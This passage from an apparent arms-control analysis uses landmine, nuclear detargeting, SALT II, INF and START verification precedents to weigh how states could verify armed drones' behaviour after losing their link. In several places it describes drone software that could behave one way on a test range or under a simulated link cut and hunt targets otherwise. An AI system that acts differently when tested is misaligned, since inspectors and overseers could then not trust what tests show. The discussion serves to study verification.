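The protocol does not require governments to publish their test results, and many of the numbers in the debate are targets, which do not measure how often a mine's timer fails after ten years in a depot. The U.S. State Department reported that the United States later wanted to tighten the limit on mines still active after 120 days from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. Switzerland proposed that the small bombs inside cluster munitions should work at least 98 per cent of the time, and the Pentagon said in January 2001 that it would aim for 99 per cent in the cluster munitions it bought from then on.

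There is better evidence that some mines fell far short of the standard. Matheson wrote that Russia appeared to have a large stock of mines that could not readily be made to destroy or deactivate themselves in a reasonable time with reasonable reliability, including the butterfly mine that Soviet forces had scattered over Afghanistan. Pakistan told the closing session that it had frozen an entire programme to produce a type of remotely delivered mine because it judged that the mine would not comply. If true, the rule had a real effect without inspectors, but the only evidence offered was Pakistan's own statement.

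Opinions differed on how much even perfect compliance would achieve. Matheson thought that the restrictions would have largely eliminated civilian casualties from mines in Cambodia, Angola, Mozambique and Afghanistan. Goldblat, in *Land-mines and blinding laser weapons*, doubted that changes in construction could significantly reduce casualties, especially after years of delay. According to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 14th Meeting (Second Part)* (1996), the International Committee of the Red Cross feared that the rules would encourage a new generation of mines that were just as dangerous in the short term.

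Evidence from the battlefield is hard to use. A deminer in Ukraine may find a live mine that should have destroyed itself, but investigators cannot calculate a failure rate from such finds unless they know how many mines were scattered and when. Fifty mines still live after 120 days could be what remains of 50,000 that met the standard exactly, or of 500 that failed at 100 times the permitted rate.

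The protocol requires the side that scatters mines to record their number and type, the date and the self-destruct time. It must share those records after the fighting stops, but it may withhold them while either side's forces are on the other's territory. The rest of the data needed for the calculation therefore comes from the side accused of breaking the rules, possibly years later.

### Testing a mine by waiting

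A controlled test avoids that problem. Testers arm unused mines somewhere safe, then count how many are left after 30 days and how many still work after 120. They don't need design documents or, if the mines come from a captured depot, the owner's permission. Mines made since the protocol entered into force must carry the country of origin, the month and year of production, and a serial or lot number, so testers can trace a bad result to a particular batch.

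The number of mines to test depends on the limit. If a share *f* of a large batch is faulty, the chance that *n* mines picked at random all pass is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The table gives the smallest *n* that brings this chance below 5 per cent when *f* equals the limit. If all *n* mines pass, that is good evidence that the true failure rate is below the limit.

| Limit being tested | Mines that must all pass |
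|---|---|
| 10% fail to self-destruct by day 30 | 29 |
| 1% of backups fail, tested separately | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 still work at day 120 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000, as the US later proposed | 29,956 |

An army that captures a few crates could therefore check the 30-day limit but would struggle with the 120-day one. It would need fewer mines, a few hundred in total, if it tested the two mechanisms separately and multiplied their failure rates. That works only if the mechanisms fail independently, which they would not if damp or a bad batch of components affected both.

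Exposing a bad design takes fewer mines. If a batch met the 10 per cent limit, a test of 20 armed mines would leave six or more intact after 30 days only about once in 90 tries. The mines must come from unused stock, because those that deminers collect from a field are mostly ones that have already failed and would make any batch look bad.

Four months is a long time to wait to learn whether mines have disarmed themselves, but it may be good enough under Nitze's standard, because much of the harm the rule is meant to prevent happens over years. A fleet of drones would do its damage much faster.

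### From batteries to parameters

Waiting works as a test for mines because the self-disarming mechanism is built into the hardware. Mines from the same lot have the same kind of timer and battery, and nobody changes those parts once the mines are scattered. Two drones running ArduPilot can have different link-loss settings even if their serial numbers are consecutive, so a lot number doesn't show what either will do. The settings are also quick to change, so a captured drone reveals only what its crew loaded for that flight.

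Software can also behave differently during a test. A drone has access to its position and the date, so a programmer could make it return home on a test range and hunt for targets everywhere else. A battery, by contrast, runs down at much the same rate in a laboratory as in a field.

Some scattered mines have a setting of sorts, because the crew can choose among several self-destruct times before launch. Testers can account for this by running the batch at the longest time. They cannot test a drone at its worst possible setting in the same way, because that setting could be a program nobody has written yet.

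The 1994 draft had a rule that transfers better to autonomous systems. It would have required that nobody could reactivate a deactivated mine without means found only in the factory that made it or a comparable plant. This is close to a rule about reversal time, since it concerns the equipment needed to undo the shutdown. In defining self-deactivation, the final protocol kept only the irreversible exhaustion of a component. The term has since appeared in proposals at the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

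A drone could have a similar part, a simple timer that is wired separately from the autopilot, cannot be reprogrammed, and permanently disables the fuze a fixed time after the last valid signal from the operator. Inspectors could test a sample from a production batch by cutting the link and waiting minutes instead of months. They would still have to trust that the owner had fitted the same timer to the other drones and had not wired a way around it.

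The length of the delay would also be hard to set. A drone needs some time after losing its link to finish an attack its operator has already ordered. But with a two-minute timer, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour could travel more than three kilometres before its fuze was disabled, far enough to find a different target.

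## The 1994 agreement to stop aiming nuclear missiles

In January 1994 the United States and Russia made a promise about computer data, namely the target assigned to each of their long-range nuclear missiles. Neither government tried to check what the other had done. This is the closest precedent for a promise about a fallback setting. Unlike a mine's battery, which runs down whatever the owner wants, a missile's target can be restored when its owner sends an order.

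### One sentence in Moscow

Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin made the promise at a summit in Moscow. The *Moscow Declaration* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1994) deals mostly with trade, European security and a space station. One sentence commits them to order "the detargeting of strategic nuclear missiles under their respective commands" by 30 May. The declaration did not define detargeting. The promise applied to long-range ballistic missiles on land and in submarines, so it left out bombers and Russia's thousands of shorter-range nuclear weapons.

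On 31 May the Defense Department (1994) announced that the American part was complete. Britain and Russia had made a similar declaration in February, with the same deadline. A British defence minister told the House of Commons (1994) that the declaration would not affect the planned deployment of warheads. *Mutual Detargeting*, an overview by the Federation of American Scientists, says that China and Russia made a similar joint statement later that year, which also ruled out using nuclear weapons first.

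China resisted an American detargeting offer for longer because it wanted a promise of no first use in return. It agreed in June 1998 without getting one, as the Arms Control Association's *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda* reported. On 7 July the Pentagon said that nobody had worked out any details and that American missiles had not been aimed at any country since 1994, according to FAS's *Mutual Detargeting News*. If so, the agreement required a change only from China.

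In Paris in May 1997, Yeltsin announced that Russia would remove the warheads from missiles aimed at NATO countries. His aides quickly explained that he meant Russia would remove only the targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge*. Inspectors could have checked whether the warheads had been removed, and putting them back would have taken far longer than restoring the targets. The Minnesota Daily reported that American officials did not know how many Russian missiles were aimed at NATO territory.

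### Empty memories and ocean targets

On the day of the declaration, the White House (1994) described the American step as "changing weapon-system control settings". Missile computers stored several possible targets, and until then a missile on routine alert had been set to one from the war plan. Three of the four American missile types (Trident I, Trident II and Peacekeeper) would now contain no targeting information. The computer in the fourth, the older Minuteman III, needed a constant alignment reference and could not be left without a target, so crews set all 500 of these missiles to points in the open ocean.

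The White House could report only that Moscow had called the measures for its own missiles "comparable". Published accounts of those measures differ. Vladimir Kozin, an arms-control official at the Russian foreign ministry, wrote in *Nukes Without Targets* (The Moscow Times) that Russia would withdraw the flight programs from all its strategic missiles. The defence journalist Pavel Felgenhauer suspected there was little to withdraw. He argued in *Strategic Detargeting* (The Moscow Times) that Soviet planners had prepared for wars against four different nuclear powers, so their missiles probably received a target only with the launch order.

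The most detailed account came from Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command systems at the Brookings Institution, who testified to a House subcommittee in March 1997. In *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting* (1997), Blair said the Russians had put their missiles on a "zero flight plan" but left the wartime targets in memory. He said the Americans had also kept their wartime targets available. That is hard to reconcile with the White House's description of missiles holding no targeting information, unless the targets were stored elsewhere in the launch system.

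### Where an accidental missile would land

Officials presented detargeting partly as protection against accidents. Blair agreed that an American missile launched by a fault would come down in the ocean. But he testified that a Russian missile launched by accident would automatically switch at the moment of launch from the zero flight plan to its primary wartime target, which might be Chicago or London.

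If Blair was right, the agreement protected Russians from accidental American launches but did not protect Americans from Russian ones, even though Americans at the time were far more worried about Russia losing control of its weapons. Anthony Lake, Clinton's national security adviser, nevertheless claimed in October 1996 that detargeting had eliminated the risk to the United States of an accidental launch. The public evidence does not show who was right, since Blair based his account on his own research and no American had inspected a Russian missile.

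Neither country's measures offered much protection against a launch by rebellious officers. Blair said that anyone able to fire an American missile without permission could easily give it a wartime target first.

An inspector who saw the "zero flight plan" setting on a Russian missile would have passed the missile, even though a fault would have made it target a city. An inspector reading a drone's parameters could miss a similar problem. A promise about how a drone behaves when it loses its link would therefore have to cover what the autopilot does after a restart or a memory error, as well as the displayed setting.

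### Ten seconds or an hour

Nobody disputed that both countries could restore their targets quickly, though estimates of the time needed ranged from ten seconds to an hour. The Russian officers' figures reached Congress through a floor debate, recorded in *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (House of Representatives, 1997), and through Waller's testimony, *Russian Nuclear Missile De-Targeting and the Presidential Narrative* (1997).

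| Who gave the estimate | Missiles | Time to restore targets | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed US official, January 1994 | American, varying by type | Minutes, "not a matter of seconds" | Briefing to reporters |
| Kozin, early 1994 | Both countries' | Minutes | Statement by a ministry official |
| General Igor Sergeyev, January 1995 | Russian | Minutes for most | Television interview with the commander of Russia's missile forces |
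| Rear Admiral Viktor Patrushev, May 1996 | Russian, on submarines | An hour, without returning to base | Remarks in a Russian magazine |
| Blair, March 1997 | Russian, in silos | Ten seconds | His own research |

The estimates may describe different things. Blair's ten seconds was the time a computer network called Signal-A needed to re-aim every silo-based missile after a single order from the General Staff. Sergeyev and the American official may have included the time crews needed to do their work. A submerged submarine also has to receive the order first. Blair thought American missiles could be re-aimed just as fast as Russian ones. None of these people published a test.

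Even the slower figures made little difference to a deliberate attack. According to Blair, Russia's procedures for firing before incoming missiles landed allowed 15 minutes from detection to launch, and ten seconds is about 1 per cent of that. He concluded that neither country had lengthened the time it needed to start a nuclear strike.

If the United States had installed a perfect sensor in every Russian silo, an alarm would have sounded the instant a missile received a wartime target. Satellites could already detect a launch about 30 minutes before the missiles arrived, so the sensors would have added only ten seconds of warning. By Nitze's standard of detection in time to respond, perfect verification would have been almost useless against a surprise attack.

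It could even have done harm. On 25 January 1995, almost eight months after the deadline, Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket and feared an American attack. The alarm reached Yeltsin and activated the suitcases from which Russian leaders can authorise a nuclear launch. Waller told Congress that Yeltsin had taken steps towards authorising the re-aiming of Russia's warheads. If American sensors had detected thousands of warheads switching to American targets, Washington might have raised its own alert, which the Russians would have been watching for.

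Better monitoring therefore cannot fully solve the problem of short reversal times. More frequent readings, which remote attestation might provide for software, would detect a change sooner, but the owner could still make it just as easily. The alternative is to make the change itself slower. Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997), in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*, argued for ending the practice of keeping missiles constantly ready to fire, but governments did not go that far. In a later chapter, *De-alerting Strategic Forces*, Blair wrote that the two countries could still launch hundreds of missiles within a very few minutes.

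### Why nobody checked

Reporters asked about verification on the day of the summit, in the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Official* (1994). The official said there would be no verification measures. When a reporter asked whether the Russians had objected to them, the official replied that "the issue didn't really come up". The official grouped detargeting with other steps that each country had taken voluntarily, such as taking bombers off alert, and contrasted these with the START treaty, which had inspections.

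There were good reasons not to raise verification. A missile in a silo looks the same whatever its target, so satellites could not show where it was aimed. An inspector would have needed to read the guidance computer, and with it perhaps the list of stored targets, which is part of the war plan. Each side would also have worried that a visitor with access to that computer might learn about the launch system or leave something behind in it. And if the wartime targets were allowed to stay in memory, the inspector could have confirmed only which one was selected during the visit.

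Kozin thought verification difficult but possible. He described a proposal to attach tamper-proof electronic tags to the missiles' computers and let the other country read the tags by satellite. He conceded that this would hardly work on submerged submarines. The tags would also need a trustworthy way to read the selected target, since proving that a computer is the original does not show which target it has stored. Kozin did not explain how the tags would read the target.

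The two militaries relied on trust. Sergeyev told the American programme *60 Minutes* that the two sides had no system of verification and were acting on "total confidence". Three years after the deadline Curt Weldon, a Republican congressman, tried to make Clinton certify whether the United States could verify the targeting of Russian missiles, how fast Russia could re-aim them, and whether they would re-aim themselves after an accidental launch. Weldon said the Pentagon had already told Congress that verification was impossible. Ron Dellums, his Democratic opponent in the debate, shared the concern but objected that Weldon was asking the president to certify things that nobody could establish.

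### Symbolic, or merely cheap?

Weldon was angry mainly about how Clinton had described the agreement. By his count, the president had told audiences 130 times that Russian missiles no longer threatened Americans, often mentioning their children. Waller counted at least 33 times that Clinton or Vice President Al Gore said no nuclear missiles were aimed at the United States, although China had refused to make such a promise. Both men favoured missile defence and thought the claims made voters complacent and weakened support for it.

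That complaint about how Clinton described the agreement is fair. He could truthfully have said that Russia had promised to stop aiming its missiles at America, but he repeatedly stated as fact that it had done so, which his own government could not confirm. Blair's objection is more fundamental. He thought the measures were "entirely cosmetic and symbolic" even if both countries had carried them out faithfully.

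The agreement's defenders claimed less for it than Clinton did. In "A Very Small Comfort", Felgenhauer accepted that detargeting made an accidental nuclear war less likely but did nothing to prevent a deliberate one. Kozin expected it to relieve some psychological pressure. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry* (1998), Clinton's spokesman called it a source of "some measure of stability". Detargeting also required almost no sacrifice. Russian commanders said publicly that their forces were as ready as before, which reassured Russians but somewhat weakened the agreement's message to other countries.

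The declaration was weak evidence of good intentions, since a government planning an attack could have made it just as easily. The talks behind it may have been more informative. According to the official who briefed reporters, the two militaries exchanged detailed accounts of how they would detarget their missiles, which would have been astonishing a few years earlier. Officers who explain their procedures give up some secrecy, and the other side can compare the details with its own intelligence.

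Governments still make declarations of this kind. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. In November, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin issued a statement that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable. Putin said the statement would not force anyone to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

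### A link-loss pledge taken on trust

Of the agreement's benefits, protection against accidents transfers best to drones, because the owner wants it too. If an armed drone's antenna fails while it is patrolling near a border in peacetime, a setting that sends it home spares both countries a crisis that neither wants. The owner has its own reasons to choose and keep that setting, so the neighbour can place some trust in a promise to do so without seeing the parameter file.

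A drone pledge would also produce a little evidence of whether it was being kept, which the missile pledge never did. Accidental missile launches are too rare to show where the missiles would go, whereas radio links fail regularly. A neighbour's radar operators might see a patrol drone break off and fly home after a fault. But they could seldom be sure that the link had failed, and they would learn nothing about the setting the drone's owner had prepared for war.

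The comparison with 1994 fails in wartime. Detargeting put a country at little disadvantage because it could restore its targets without losing any useful time if it decided to fight. A drone that must not look for its own targets is at a disadvantage for as long as the enemy keeps jamming, so its owner would have a strong incentive to drop the limit on the first day of fighting and no reason to announce it. A government could reasonably rely on an unverified pledge for peacetime patrols, but it would have no good basis for relying on it beyond that.

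Wrongly believing the other side's promise could be worse with drones than with missiles. Nobody in a Russian or American command post had to act on the belief that the other side's missiles were aimed at the sea. But a soldier who sees an armed drone approaching has to decide whether to jam it, and may do so because its owner has promised that it will then return to base. If the promise is false, jamming the drone starts its search for a target.

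## Nuclear treaties that tied hidden functions to visible evidence

Nobody tried to verify the 1994 detargeting pledge, partly because a missile looks the same from outside whatever its target. Negotiators of other nuclear treaties had already faced this problem when they wanted to limit what an aircraft could carry, which missile a sealed canister held and how many warheads a missile could release. An ordinary photograph might not show any of these. They made progress by agreeing on physical signs that the other side could observe and the owner could not easily fake.

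### Aircraft that had to look different

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II treaty in June 1979. It capped each country's long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers at a combined 2,400, later falling to 2,250. Tankers and patrol aircraft did not count toward the cap, but some shared an airframe with a bomber.

The negotiators' solution was the "functionally related observable difference". The treaty's text, published by the Federation of American Scientists (1979), defines this as a visible feature that indicates whether an aircraft can perform a heavy bomber's mission. An aircraft without bomb-bay doors, for example, cannot drop bombs from inside its fuselage. An analyst would first identify the aircraft's type from a satellite photograph. Every aircraft of a bomber type counted under the treaty unless it had such a difference, so the owner had to provide the evidence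 for an exemption. The Soviet Union agreed to modify 31 Myasishchev bombers that it used as tankers. Both countries also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them.

The rule had exceptions. Existing heavy bombers without long-range cruise missiles needed only to look different from the outside than those that carried them, even if the difference did not affect what they could carry. The Tu-142, an anti-submarine relative of the Tu-95 bomber, was exempt without any visible difference. The two governments also argued over the Backfire, a Soviet bomber whose range was disputed, and the Soviet Union addressed it in a separate statement. A study published by the Nautilus Institute (2012) describes that argument in three congressional committees. Neither country ratified SALT II, but both observed it until 1986, according to the Center for Arms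 Control and Non-Proliferation.

The equivalent for link loss would be a drone that visibly lacks the parts it needs to find targets alone. To find targets, a drone needs a sensor and a processor that can interpret the sensor's data. The processor is the better sign of this ability, because a human operator needs a camera too. In some simple attack drones, the camera sends its picture straight to the radio transmitter, and the autopilot never processes it. These drones cannot search for targets by sight, whatever their parameters. But inspectors would have to open the drones to see this difference.

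A rule against onboard processors would also forbid too much. A drone that finishes an attack on a truck its operator has marked needs much the same camera and processor as a drone that picks its own truck. States could therefore use the rule to enforce a promise that drones will break off every attack when they lose their link, but not a promise like the Pentagon's 2012 clause, which let drones finish attacks on targets an operator had already selected.

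Requiring a hardware change would at least slow down cheating. Changing a parameter takes seconds and needs no parts, whereas fitting a processor board might take a technician 30 minutes. At that rate, 500 technicians would need ten hours to convert 10,000 drones, and someone would have to buy and store 10,000 boards beforehand.

SALT II also had a rule for cases where no visible difference existed. If a country had tested one type of launcher with a multiple-warhead missile, every launcher of that type counted as a multiple-warhead launcher. The treaty applied the same rule to drones. Once a country had tested or deployed a type of pilotless guided aircraft to deliver weapons, all aircraft of that type counted as weapon carriers. Unarmed drones had to look different from cruise missiles or they would count as cruise missiles.

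A modern version might treat every drone of a given model as autonomous once anyone saw one hunt for targets after losing its link. Inspectors would not need to read each drone's settings, and an owner who wanted an exemption would have to build a visibly different model. But states would have to agree on what witnesses saw, and a model would remain exempt until someone saw one hunt this way.

### Limiting the airframe instead of the software

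Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, accept that a "smart" weapon can look much like a "dumb" one. One of their proposals would avoid the need to tell them apart by limiting features that are easy to see and hard to change, such as size, weight, endurance, payload or warhead, rather than software. Governments worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, including those under human control. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile, whether or not a particular missile carried a nuclear warhead.

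A limit on an airframe would count every drone that uses it, whatever software the drone carries. It therefore avoids the usual objection to regulating visible features, which is that two identical airframes can carry different software. Any rule that exempts remotely controlled versions would still fail for that reason.

A complete ban would be among the easiest drone rules to verify, but it would also be among the hardest to negotiate. Altmann saw the same difficulty with a ban on all armed drones, because too many countries already own them. Lamberth and Scharre themselves argue that governments resist limits on weapons of high military value, and that bans are easier before armed forces rely on a weapon.

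A limit on endurance might be more acceptable. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone with a 15-minute battery can travel 25 kilometres, while one that flies for two hours can travel 200. A limit would restrict how far a drone could go in search of targets after losing its communications link, though it would not prevent the search. Inspectors could check a battery or fuel tank without reading any code. Armed forces would object that armed patrols under human control also need long flights.

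Lamberth and Scharre also suggest regulating behaviour that other countries can observe, such as how uncrewed warships act near other vessels, but they concede that a software update could quickly change that behaviour. In their history of earlier limits, rules that allowed a weapon in some circumstances and forbade it in others generally fared worse in wartime than complete bans, and a link-loss rule is conditional in this way. Rules that armed forces could break by accident were also fragile. Britain and Germany at first refrained from bombing each other's cities in the Second World War, but that restraint collapsed after German bombers strayed off course and hit central London in August 1940. A drone whose tracker jumps to the wrong vehicle could have a similar effect.

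### Counting warheads through a canister wall

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The ban covered the Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads, but not the longer-range SS-25, which carried one. The Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 bases to hold SS-25s. Both missiles travelled in sealed canisters, and American negotiators worried that an SS-25 canister might conceal an SS-20.

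The plutonium in a warhead constantly emits neutrons, some of which pass through the canister wall. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how inspectors used them:

1. In the summer of 1989, an American team measured missiles at one SS-20 base and one SS-25 base. Their Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmark.
2. On later visits to converted bases, inspectors measured the outside of each canister while their hosts watched and recorded the same data.
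3. A missile passed if its reading was within 50 per cent of the benchmark. Otherwise the hosts had to open the canister.
4. Whatever the readings, inspectors could choose one canister at random and have it opened.

The margin could be wide because three warheads would give a much higher reading than one. If one warhead gave a reading of 100, three similar warheads would give roughly 300, while anything from 50 to 150 would pass. An SS-20 with two of its warheads removed might also have passed, which is why the random opening mattered. The wide margin also meant that inspectors did not need to measure the warhead precisely. Concern about such measurements later led to information barriers. According to *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, the radiation measurement was the treaty's only verification provision that dealt with a weapon's nuclear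 components.

Each country could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, and both used all 60. Up to 30 American inspectors lived outside the missile factory at Votkinsk, which had once assembled SS-20s and still produced SS-25s, but they could not enter the plant. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains that the two missiles had similar first stages, but the second stage was 2.87 metres long on an SS-20 and 3.07 metres on an SS-25. An American X-ray machine called CargoScan measured the second stage through the wall of the railway wagon. Inspectors could also have a canister opened eight times a year.

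CargoScan caused a serious dispute in early 1990, when Soviet officials objected to its safety procedures and to how it stored data on magnetic tape. On 9 March three wagons left without being scanned, although the Soviets opened the canister in one of them. The American secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister, as the Federation of American Scientists recounts. Experts from both countries then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes to the procedures, and CargoScan was working by the end of the month.

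A later dispute ended the treaty. *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* (Kristensen, 2014) reported an American finding that Russia had tested a cruise missile of forbidden range. Russia said that the missile, the 9M729, could not fly that far. In December 2018 it refused to let Americans inspect the missile, according to *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile* (The Moscow Times, 2018). The treaty's inspection rights had expired in 2001. A cruise missile's range also depends on its fuel and engine, which are harder to judge from outside than the number of warheads. In 1990 both governments had wanted the inspections to work, and *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, concludes that resolving such disputes often depends more on politics than on technique.

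The INF method suggests a test for drones. Both sides would first record what a drone that returns home and a drone that hunts each do after losing their link. Inspectors would then choose drones at random from a hangar, have them flown over a range with decoy vehicles, and cut the link whenever they chose. Without decoys, a drone searching for targets might look like one merely continuing its route.

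The inspectors would have to decide how to cut the link. Switching off the operator's transmitter would reveal little about the drone's resistance to jamming. But software can distinguish a missing signal from a jammed one, so a drone might return home in that test and search for targets when jammed. Testing with real jamming would expose this difference, but it would also show a rival how much power it takes to break the link. Rivals could instead watch ordinary military exercises from a distance, though they would seldom know when a link had failed.

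Either test is weaker evidence than a neutron reading, because a warhead emits neutrons whether or not inspectors are present. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) present the INF detectors as a model of good verification, but argue that AI in general has no comparable physical measurement that experts could check against an objective standard.

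### Reading a missile's test flights

A missile on a test flight broadcasts measurements, known as telemetry, to its engineers. How much the missile can carry and how many warheads it can release aren't visible from outside, but other countries can estimate both from telemetry picked up by their listening stations.

The main clue is acceleration, which equals thrust divided by mass. Suppose a hypothetical final stage weighs 1,000 kilograms without its warheads, carries three 300-kilogram warheads and has a constant thrust of 3,800 newtons. Ignoring the fuel it burns, it accelerates at 2.0 metres per second squared with all three warheads aboard. Its acceleration jumps to 2.4 after one release, 2.9 after two and 3.8 after three. An analyst can count the jumps and work out the weight of each warhead.

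Encrypting the telemetry would hide all this. SALT II allowed encryption except where it impeded verification. That rule invited argument, because a government that complained would have had to reveal which signals it relied on. The 1991 START treaty was much stricter. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information* sets out its rules. The testing country had to hand over recordings of all the telemetry within 50 days, or 65 in the Federation's amended text. It also had to explain the data format, identify the measurements needed to calculate acceleration, and let the other side acquire playback equipment. A country that received a poor tape had 45 days to complain, and the sender then had 30 days to explain or replace it. Encryption remained legal in a few narrow cases, but never for data on how the missile's stages or its warhead-releasing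 mechanism worked.

START had a rule for one kind of link loss. When a warhead re-enters the atmosphere, hot charged gas forms around it and blocks its radio signal. The testing country could record data on board during this blackout, but had to hand over the tape if it recovered one. Where possible, the warhead also had to broadcast its measurements before and after the blackout, along with some of the data recorded during the blackout. The other side could check that the tape was genuine by comparing it with the broadcast.

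A drone treaty could copy this arrangement. During a link-loss test, the drone would record the time of the last valid signal, its flight mode, its position, and whether it had selected a target or armed its fuze. After regaining contact, it would broadcast part of that record unencrypted, and the owner would deliver the full record later. The other side could compare both with its own radar track of the flight.

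The treaty would have to specify those measurements. START did not require the testing country to take any particular measurement on board a missile, although the country always had to supply an acceleration profile, using engineering estimates if necessary. Under a similarly worded rule, a drone's owner could comply by sharing logs that omitted target selection.

New missiles are also harder to test in secret than drone software. A country can hardly rely on a missile it has never flown, and a long-range launch is difficult to hide. But developers can test a change to a drone's fallback behaviour in a simulator or on an ordinary-looking flight. Shared data would show how the declared software behaved in the declared tests, but nothing about a version the owner had kept back.

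### What remains of New START

The United States and Russia also disagreed about telemetry in the talks on New START, START's successor. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reported that Russia no longer wanted to share it and that the dispute was delaying the treaty. As a compromise, the two countries agreed to exchange data on up to five launches a year, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. On all other launches, the missile's owner could hide its signals by any method, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New START Annex on Telemetry*. The official text from the U.S. Department of Defense also excludes data originating in the warheads' re-entry vehicles.

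New START relied more on direct counting. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that inspectors could choose a missile at short notice and count its re-entry vehicles, which the host could cover as long as inspectors could still count them. Inspectors also carried neutron detectors to confirm that an object was not nuclear, as *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018) describes. INF inspectors had used neutron detectors for the opposite purpose.

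Under New START, each country could make 18 inspections a year. Woolf counted 16 American and 17 Russian inspections in the first 11 months. The State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) reports that both countries reached 18 in 2011. The Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* gives a total of 328 inspections and 21,727 notifications since February 2011. At the full rate of 36 inspections a year for the two countries combined, 328 would take about nine years, which fits with the pandemic halting visits in early 2020.

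The inspections never resumed. Russia refused one in August 2022 and suspended its participation in New START in February 2023. It had stopped sending notifications by March 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. The United States then withheld its telemetry. The treaty expired in February 2026, ending the legal right to inspections and data exchanges. According to Wan, Tefera and colleagues in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, no successor is in sight, and the two largest nuclear arsenals lack a formal monitoring framework for the first time in decades. Each country now has to rely on its own satellites and other intelligence.

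Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems, including those of the INF Treaty, START and New START, had no known major failures while they operated and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Under weaker systems, international inspectors repeatedly missed secret nuclear facilities in countries whose declared sites they were checking. The true record may be worse than the known one, since some cheating may never have been discovered.

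Baker is cautiously optimistic about applying these methods to AI, but only for the training of models on thousands of specialised chips in data centres, where inspectors could count and examine the chips. A drone needs only a small processor to run a model that has already been trained, so his optimism does not extend to fallback settings. His finding that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones may be more useful here. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. States could likewise start with link-loss tests of unarmed patrol drones, which would expose fewer secrets.

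### Three inspections or seven

None of these methods removed all doubt, so governments also had to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some tremors. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the talks on a complete ban failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

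Suppose there were 50 suspicious tremors a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors picked which to visit at random. Three inspections would have a 28 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 55 per cent chance. No seismologist could say whether 28 per cent was enough to deter Moscow or whether 55 per cent was enough to reassure Washington. Daley describes each number of inspections as a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept.

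Daley also describes how opponents of a ban used real technical uncertainty. A country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but how well this would work depended on the geology and construction. Opponents could assume the best case for the cheater and argue that any remaining possibility of cheating ruled out a treaty. Opponents of a link-loss agreement would have an easier task, because they could always describe another version of the software that no inspector had tested. If inspectors demanded more access in response, the owner would have more reason to fear espionage and refuse.

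Even if a drone test worked perfectly, states would still face a choice like the one in 1963. Suppose inspectors cut the links of 50 randomly chosen drones each year, and no drone can detect the test. Suppose also that ordinary faults keep 2 per cent of drones from returning in any fleet, and that an owner who cheats has also set one drone in ten to hunt.

| Failures allowed in 50 tests | Chance of accusing an honest state | Chance of passing a cheating state |
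|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 0.2% |
| Up to three | 2% | 14% |

A government that feared a surprise attack might allow no failures and accept false accusations in most years, while one that mainly wanted the agreement to survive would probably allow three failures.

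## Inspecting a nuclear warhead without seeing its design

New START inspectors could count covered warheads and confirm that an object was not nuclear, but they could not measure whether a warhead was genuine. A treaty on dismantling warheads would need that measurement, because a cheating state could hand over a fake and keep the real one. But a warhead's gamma rays and neutrons reveal the amount and arrangement of its nuclear material. For more than 30 years, physicists have tried to build a device that takes the measurement without revealing those details.

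Software inspection raises the same two problems. A drone's owner has good reason to hide settings that an enemy could exploit, and the inspector has to rely on equipment that the owner could have altered. Nuclear states also have a legal reason for secrecy, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids them to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons and so prevents them from showing a warhead's design to an international inspector.

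### Certification and authentication

An information barrier is equipment that measures a secret object and shows the inspector only an agreed answer, such as yes or no. The object's owner, usually called the host, needs to establish that the equipment leaks nothing else and is safe to use near a weapon, which is called certification. The inspector needs to establish that the equipment works as intended and that nobody has tampered with it, which is called authentication.

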